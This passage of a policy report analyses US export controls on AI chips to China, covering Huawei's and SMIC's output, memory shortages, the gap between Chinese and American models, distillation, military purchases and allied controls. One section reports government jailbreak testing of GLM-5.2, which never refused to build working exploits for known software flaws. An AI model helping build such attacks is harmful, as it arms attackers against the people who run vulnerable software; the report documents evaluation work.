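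Epoch infers from a photograph and the 950PR's modest memory speed that the chip does not use HBM. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that a Huawei card with this chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei designed this memory but has not named its manufacturer. If that is right, China may already make more HBM than Epoch thinks.

### Why the factories are behind

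Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes, each of which adds cost and slows production. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5-nanometre density until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead.

A second difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a chip has no defects shrinks exponentially with its area. In an example from Epoch, a process on which 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would produce only 12 per cent working chips at 800 square millimetres.

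This probably explains why the Ascend 950's two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the older 910C, although larger dies would have given it more computing power. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 18 per cent of the larger dies and 35 per cent of the smaller ones would be usable. TSMC, whose production is more reliable, made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950's.

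SMIC could still make more AI chips than Huawei has the memory to finish. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that a third of that would yield millions of Ascend dies. But the same factories also serve phone makers and other chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that SMIC's roughly 7-nanometre process is running at more than 93 per cent of capacity, so logic dies could become scarce again once Huawei has more memory.

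Memory is the tighter limit for now. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning memory dies, connecting them with vertical wires and stacking them, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Chinese chip designers. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests the samples performed more like the previous generation.

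CXMT nevertheless plans to start production. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage. This is one of the clearest cases of a control speeding up a Chinese product. CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85 per cent on ordinary memory, its main business, in the first half of 2026. If Huawei could buy Korean HBM, CXMT would have much less reason to make a product that it mostly has to throw away.

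### How far Huawei could get by 2030

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch thinks its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. In that year Huawei would make about one million H100e and Nvidia nearly a hundred million. This scenario leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which account for half of Huawei's units in 2026. At half an H100e each, those chips equal 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. The 1 per cent figure is therefore better read as an estimate of what Chinese HBM can support than as a forecast of Huawei's total output.

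Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it in 2028, its output would rise to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That much smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

The reasons for the gap in computing power change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. The memory control would then matter less, and the limits on lithography machines would matter more.

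Chinese chip production could grow very quickly without catching up with Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, but no more than 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Chris McGuire makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, close to Nvidia's projected total for 2028.

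### Signs of faster progress

In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Huawei says the new generation will be twice as fast as the 950. Epoch expects SMIC to make both on the same process, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The earlier launch suggests that design work is going well, but it is weaker evidence about production. Huawei's chairman did not explain at the launch event how the company would make enough chips.

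CXMT's growth is more impressive. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and is building or planning factories that could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. The American control on HBM did not cause these profits, which come mainly from ordinary memory that has become expensive, though they could later pay for HBM production. But Epoch's forecast already assumes CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, so this expansion is not a further reason to expect Huawei to catch up.

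Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips, while a Huawei system due at the end of 2026 will connect up to 8,192. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks such engineering is narrowing the effective gap between the two companies.

The comparison somewhat overstates the performance of Huawei's system. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's larger system, data between distant chips passes through several layers of switches, where congestion may slow it. The system works best on tasks that programmers can divide so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Even then, linking chips only helps customers get more out of the chips they have. Huawei may also be scaling back. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that a newly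 announced system connects 4,096 of the Ascend 960s, apparently fewer than Huawei had planned, according to the analyst Rui Ma.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into a given area without better lithography. American export rules do not cover most of the tools this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The controls have probably made stacking more urgent for Huawei, but Nvidia is pursuing it too. Epoch expects Nvidia's first stacked AI chip in 2028 and Huawei's in 2030.

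### A large share of China, a small share of the world

Huang says the restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huawei can dominate that market and still produce very little of the world's computing power. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, which implies a Chinese total equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. If no foreign chips entered China, Huawei would have about 80 per cent of the market, but its output would still be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

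If three million H200s reached China, each worth about one H100e, Huawei's share would fall to 21 per cent even though it had made the same number of chips. Market share is therefore a poor measure of production, although a high share does show that Huawei has few competitors in China and may help the company improve its software.

Chinese data centres show the difference in scale. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimate in a separate report, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A larger site with Huawei chips in the same region, which ByteDance may use, has 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Epoch thinks both sites use 910C chips, many of which contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

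### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

By turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell, Beijing has tested the idea that sales keep China dependent on American technology.

In August 2025, a month after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The officials suspected the chip had hidden features such as tracking, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). Nvidia stopped production, which left 700,000 chips meant for China idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China.

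The regulators had concluded that Chinese chips were now about as good as the models Nvidia could sell in China, according to Euro2day's *Απαγόρευσε η Κίνα τη χρήση τσιπ τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Nvidia*. This supports part of Huang's argument. The American limits had weakened Nvidia's products so much that Beijing could refuse them without losing much.

The H200 was harder for China to refuse. In December 2025 Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). By July 2026 they were ready to let leading AI companies apply for a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*,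 that Beijing wanted temporary relief for training models but still aimed for self-sufficiency. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running finished models.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter. Either most of them are unsold stock or CNA's anonymous sources overstated the number.

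Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, one seller was asking more than six million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If Beijing had let companies buy them, they would probably have become more dependent on Nvidia, as Huang predicts. Beijing seems to fear this dependence, since it is holding back chips that its own AI developers need. Washington therefore cannot create dependence just by approving sales, because Beijing can admit American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

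Another possible explanation for Beijing's refusals is that it was holding out for a Blackwell chip, as Patel and colleagues suspected in 2025. They predicted that it would relent once Huawei ran short of memory. The limited approvals in 2026 fit that prediction better than the chips still waiting in Hong Kong do.

### What China would have built without the controls

Patel and colleagues also estimated how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's production. They calculated that Huawei could make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, and more than five million if it had enough memory for all the logic dies China could produce. Five million 910Cs would equal about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

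The forecast of 300,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM has held up well, and Epoch's later figure is 240,000. But Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in total without more foreign HBM, and it is on course for 1.5 million. The difference is partly because foreign memory lasted longer than they expected, and half of Huawei's output is a chip designed around slower memory. The control reduced Huawei's output, but by less than the forecast implied, because Huawei changed its designs.

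The estimate of five million comes from a production model that removes the memory shortage but leaves everything else in place, including the restrictions on Nvidia. Without those restrictions, many Chinese customers would have kept buying Nvidia's chips, and Huawei might never have planned for five million. The model therefore supports the view that the memory control slows Chinese production, but it does not show what would have happened with no controls at all.

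Without the controls, Huawei could have kept ordering its dies from TSMC and its memory from Samsung. It would probably have better chips today, though perhaps fewer Chinese buyers, but SMIC would lack one of its most important customers. Blablová and Rahman write that the controls made Huawei and SMIC indispensable to each other. Huawei has also begun to build its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking machines rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

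Huang is therefore probably right that the controls pushed China to build more of the supply chain at home, and sooner. There is much weaker evidence that the controls have so far given China more or better AI chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks, which it would have little reason to do if they were helping its chip industry more than hurting it.

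## What the shortage has done to Chinese AI models and military AI

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones, although American developers have perhaps 16 times as much compute for training. Having less compute has probably made Chinese models weaker, but the gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. Chinese developers have partly compensated by using efficient designs and learning from American models.

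### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers made every model that has led the index since 2023.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question, to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu.

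Tom's Hardware reports more recent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence based on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks.

| Source and date | Chinese model | American model | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best at each date | Best at each date | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
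| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 800 | GPT-5.5: 1,260 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 | Anthropic's best: 83.4 | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Could reach 9 months, according to Tom's Hardware |

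CAISI's gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 per cent, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a similar gap of 2.7 per cent in the spring.

Small gaps between scores can be misleading because the best models get nearly everything right on many tests. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 solved 99 per cent of one set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench is better evidence because developers cannot train on questions they have not seen. The choice of tests also explains why V4 Pro is about two months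 behind in DeepSeek's own figures but eight months behind in CAISI's.

A gap in months also depends on the day of measurement. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September 2025, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, which was released in April, so the gap was then about five months. Moonshot and DeepSeek released models in November and December that scored no higher, and by the end of the year the gap had grown to eight months. These scores are uncertain by about three points or more, which could change the gap by months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to each country's progress and measure the distance between them, as CAISI did in May.

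Some figures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in the first part of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer gap for hacking and related skills. These figures are relevant because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but they leave out any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

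President Trump has claimed a longer lead. In August 2026 he said the United States was "way ahead", according to Gulf News' *'Digital oil': US 'way ahead' of China in AI, Trump claims*, and in September he put the lead at a year or more. The longest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, but none of the 2026 measurements supports a lead of a year or more.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did more than any other model that year to persuade people that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, including web page design. In a broader ranking, it also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up at the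 frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Other tests were less favourable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing institutes, found K3 well below the best recent models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind overall and noted that its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, which uses more computing power per answer.

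By November, K3's successor was 18 points behind on Artificial Analysis' index, partly because the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse and partly because American companies had released stronger models.

### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is the best-known example of Chinese efficiency. It is a mixture of experts, which means that its parameters are divided into groups and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb gives the computing this takes:

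training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens
= 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. If the model had used every parameter for every token, the run would have needed 18 times as much computation, or about what Epoch thinks OpenAI used for GPT-5. A model that used all its parameters would probably have been better. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 and compressed the data that the model keeps in memory while generating text. The reported cost of about $6 million covers the final training run but not the research before it.

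Such designs have continued to lower the cost of using DeepSeek's models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them too.

A rough calculation suggests that shared progress in efficiency cannot explain the whole result. Suppose a developer has a sixteenth of its rival's training compute, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei estimates. The developer needs two years to reach its rival's present level, since 4 × 4 = 16. If its compute also triples every year, it needs a little over one year. The measured gap is closer to half a year. Chinese developers may be using compute more efficiently than American ones, putting a larger share of it into their flagship models, or copying American work.

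### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It helps most in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out particular tasks. American companies now spend heavily on that stage. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training rose from 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. A company that distills a stronger model can avoid some of this cost.

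In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models in this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports that the Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in April baseless. Also in September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and connected some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

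People close to the Chinese developers gave more independent evidence, speaking anonymously to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One said American safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced K3's performance and credits changes in the model's architecture.

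Both could be partly true. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but a lot for teaching an existing model to reason. Distillation would also fit thezvi's impression that K3 is closer to American models in post-training than in pre-training. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weak cyber results. This is plausible, because a model trained this way can learn only from the answers it receives, and American developers block many requests about hacking.

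Distillation also makes it harder to judge the effect of the November 2026 rule on remote access. If the gap widens in 2027, supporters of controls will credit the loss of rented chips, but American developers improved their defences against distillation at about the same time. GLM-5.5 was already late in November, when the rule had only just taken effect, so its first delay is better evidence for the effect of those defences than for the effect of the rule.

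### Why Chinese developers publish their models

Publishing a model's parameters suits a company that is short of chips, because users can run the model on their own hardware or rent it from someone else. Other developers can also improve it at their own expense. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially for small models.

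The same paper uses GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to look for a connection with export controls. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers made 0.143 more copies per language-model project per week to work on, compared with 0.012 more for American developers. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards compressing models and running them cheaply. These changes coincided with the controls but may have had other causes, since interest in AI was rising quickly at the time and the Chinese government had encouraged open source since at least 2015.

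Developers give commercial reasons for releasing open models. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese users pay little for text and chatbot services, so growth depends on customers abroad, whom an open model can attract. The shortage has probably made this strategy more attractive without being its only cause.

### Training, serving users and testing for safety

The shortage is clearest in training. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since July 2025, and it expects the interval to double if it loses all its overseas computing. One source told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for chips in Europe and reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, but in November it instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with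 750 billion.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large first stage of training, and that the gap with American models should widen in the near term. Developers who have already adapted to Chinese chips will cope more easily. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware, according to Graylin and colleagues, but engineers who do this spend time on the chips that they could have spent on the model. Scarcity also limits smaller experiments. Qian writes that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas, which makes it harder for those companies to recruit people from American companies.

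The shortage's effect on service to users is less clear. Bajarin (2026), in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, reports that Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after K3's release and paused new subscriptions. A successful launch can overwhelm any company's servers, but a company with few chips takes longer to recover. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chips are only part of the reason, since many Chinese chatbots are free and a price war has reduced margins. Bloomberg Intelligence says the industry might remain unprofitable until 2030.

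Little evidence suggests that compute is the main limit on safety testing. Z.ai faces the same shortage as its Chinese rivals, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 harder to hijack or trick with known techniques than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on ten known software flaws. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. These results seem to depend more on what Z.ai chose to block than on how many chips it had.

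### What the Chinese military buys

Officials justify the controls on military grounds. Most public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from tenders, in which military units and defence companies invite bids or announce winners. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for the research centre CSET, identified 97 AI chips in purchase records from 2020. American companies such as Nvidia and Xilinx designed nearly all of them.

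The PLA kept seeking small numbers of American chips after October 2022. Reuters reported in January 2024 that one unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and then one H100. In October 2025, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that military contractors were increasingly claiming to use Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

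Tenders leave out secret purchases and computing that the PLA gets from state laboratories or cloud companies, so it probably uses much more computing than they show. But many military tasks need few chips. A drone can recognise vehicles with a small model on a single processor. Even a large language model like GLM-5.4 fits in one server. Its 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. The PLA can download an open-weight model for free and run it without an internet connection.

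Export controls therefore cannot keep AI out of the Chinese military. A few smuggled servers would be enough, and Huawei's chips would be adequate for many purposes. A stronger argument for the controls concerns abilities that only the best models have, above all in hacking. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the test's goals and Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57 per cent. A military would also need a great deal of compute to run thousands of hacking agents at once or to analyse everything it intercepts.

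This is a reason to prefer broad controls to a ban limited to military buyers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 Chinese military contract notices related to AI for CSET and found that many of the suppliers were civilian companies and universities. When a commercial developer publishes a stronger model, the PLA can use it too. Washington can therefore delay the PLA's most advanced AI only by delaying Chinese commercial AI too, which gives some support to Beijing's complaint that the controls are meant to contain China.

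Present evidence suggests the delay is a matter of months. Those months help defend against hacking if American companies use them to repair the flaws their own models find. They help much less against drones and other systems that already work with older chips.

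## Whether allies and third countries will keep the controls

Export controls stop a buyer only if no other country sells a good enough substitute. Suppose Washington forbids Lam Research, a Californian maker of machines that etch patterns into silicon, to supply a Chinese factory. If Tokyo Electron of Japan sells the factory a comparable machine, the factory loses a few months at most. Lam loses the sale, and Tokyo Electron can spend the proceeds on beating Lam's next design. The control then mainly hurts the United States. ASML's EUV machines have no substitute, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China by itself.

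Each supplier country therefore does best if the others refuse to sell and its own companies keep selling. Washington tries to change this incentive by persuading allied governments that Chinese chips threaten them too, and by using access to the American market as leverage. Malaysia, for example, promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to align with American export controls in return for better tariff terms. If these methods fail, Washington can use the foreign direct product rule or threaten to put companies on the Entity List.

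When the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls of their own, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption let allies keep regulating their own companies' exports, provided their rules roughly matched what the United States wanted.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

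During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses CoCom as one of the precedents for AI controls. The committee began work in Paris in 1950 and grew to 17 members (most of NATO plus Japan and Australia). They agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale.

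No treaty bound the members of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. But they relied on American protection, and a 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Some companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress barred both companies' products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export law.

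Washington had less success when it acted without its allies' agreement. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure in November.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and in 1996 a larger group founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members add items to a common list by consensus, but each decides for itself which exports to license, so no member can block another's sale as it could under CoCom. Any member can still block a new control, and Russia has reportedly held up additions to the list since the invasion of Ukraine. Western governments have responded by adopting matching national lists outside Wassenaar, for example on quantum computers.

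A new CoCom would be harder to run because the allies trade far more with China than they ever did with the Soviet bloc. China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*), or about €9.5 billion.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an arrangement to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Immersion machines print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses them in place of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Both countries had to act because Japan's Nikon also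 makes immersion machines.

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of ASML lithography machine, which Dutch rules did not cover, if they were going to advanced Chinese chip factories. A year later the Dutch government extended its own licensing to those models, so ASML could again apply to it for export licences. The Dutch had accepted most of the American policy to regain control over licensing decisions.

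American supporters of stricter rules object that many of these controls depend on who the customer is. The House Select Committee on China cites Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre production line at a Shanghai factory that neither the United States nor its allies had restricted. By the time governments agree that a factory is advanced, it may already have all the machines it needs. Checking what happens to machines after delivery is also difficult, because inspectors need permission from Chinese authorities, may wait months for a visit and travel with Chinese security staff.

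The MATCH Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would place the most important machines under a China-wide ban. Under the April committee text (US House of Representatives, 2026), American agencies would have to begin talks with allied supplier countries as soon as the act becomes law. In the Senate version that Zhang describes, the agencies have 150 days to get comparable controls, plus up to 90 more under certain conditions. After that, Washington would impose the controls itself, using the foreign direct product rule, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Goodlander, a cosponsor. If those deadlines survive in the final text and the president signs it at the end of December 2026, the allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension.

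The dispute is sharpest over servicing. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so stopping service can reduce a factory's output even if China bought the machines years ago, which a ban on new sales cannot do. The Senate version would have required licences to service machines at designated factories, and officials would normally have refused them. Eastland reports that the version cleared for the defence bill requires companies to get American permission but does not ban servicing outright. A Dutch engineer could therefore need American approval to repair a Dutch machine in China.

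Withdrawing ASML's engineers would probably not stop the machines at once. The Select Committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines using second-hand parts and engineers from other companies. But improvised maintenance tends to cause longer stoppages and more faulty chips, which would matter to SMIC when its factories are running near capacity.

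The Dutch government has openly objected to the MATCH act, calling its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that "our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes the objection as a matter of sovereignty as well as of economic risk to ASML.

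ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. There is some evidence for this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. China began this work because it could not buy ASML's EUV machines. But seven years after the Dutch ban, it still prints its best chips on imported DUV equipment. A wider ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but Chinese chipmakers would probably lose several years of output first.

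The commercial cost of the controls to ASML is falling. The company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. Japan may have more to lose, since China accounted for nearly half of Tokyo Electron's sales in the spring of 2024. The Japanese government also has to consider Chinese retaliation against the country's carmakers, which need Chinese minerals.

The Netherlands has already faced Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

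### Korean memory and Taiwanese factories

South Korea's main contribution to the controls is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though the United States, not South Korea, imposed the HBM ban. Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling HBM directly to China because the American rule of December 2024 applied to them, and Samsung shipped as much as it could before the deadline. This suggests that Korean companies will do what the rule requires but cannot be expected to do more unprompted.

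HBM makers currently lose little revenue by obeying the controls. The Select Committee notes that all three large makers warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply, so any stack that China cannot buy goes to another customer. The makers will have more reason to resist the controls when HBM is plentiful again and Chinese buyers are among the few with unmet demand.

Washington has a second hold over the Korean companies. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes more than a third of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Both factories use American machines. The companies had standing permission to import these machines until the end of 2025, when BIS replaced it with approvals for 2026 only. Having to reapply every year gives the companies good reason to stay on friendly terms with BIS, but also to build their next factories outside China.

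Taiwan has strong reasons to keep the controls. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips and earns only about a tenth of its revenue in China, and Taiwan depends on American support against a possible Chinese invasion. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply them. TSMC also faces a possible US penalty of $1 billion over the dies that Sophgo passed to Huawei, according to the Select Committee.

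Taiwan is the least likely of the suppliers to abandon the controls, but it worries about US pressure on TSMC to build more factories in Arizona. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for chips made in Taiwan helps protect them, and each advanced factory abroad slightly reduces that need.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states want to become large sellers of AI computing. They have cheap energy, land and plenty of money but make no chips, so Washington can set conditions on sales to them. The Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

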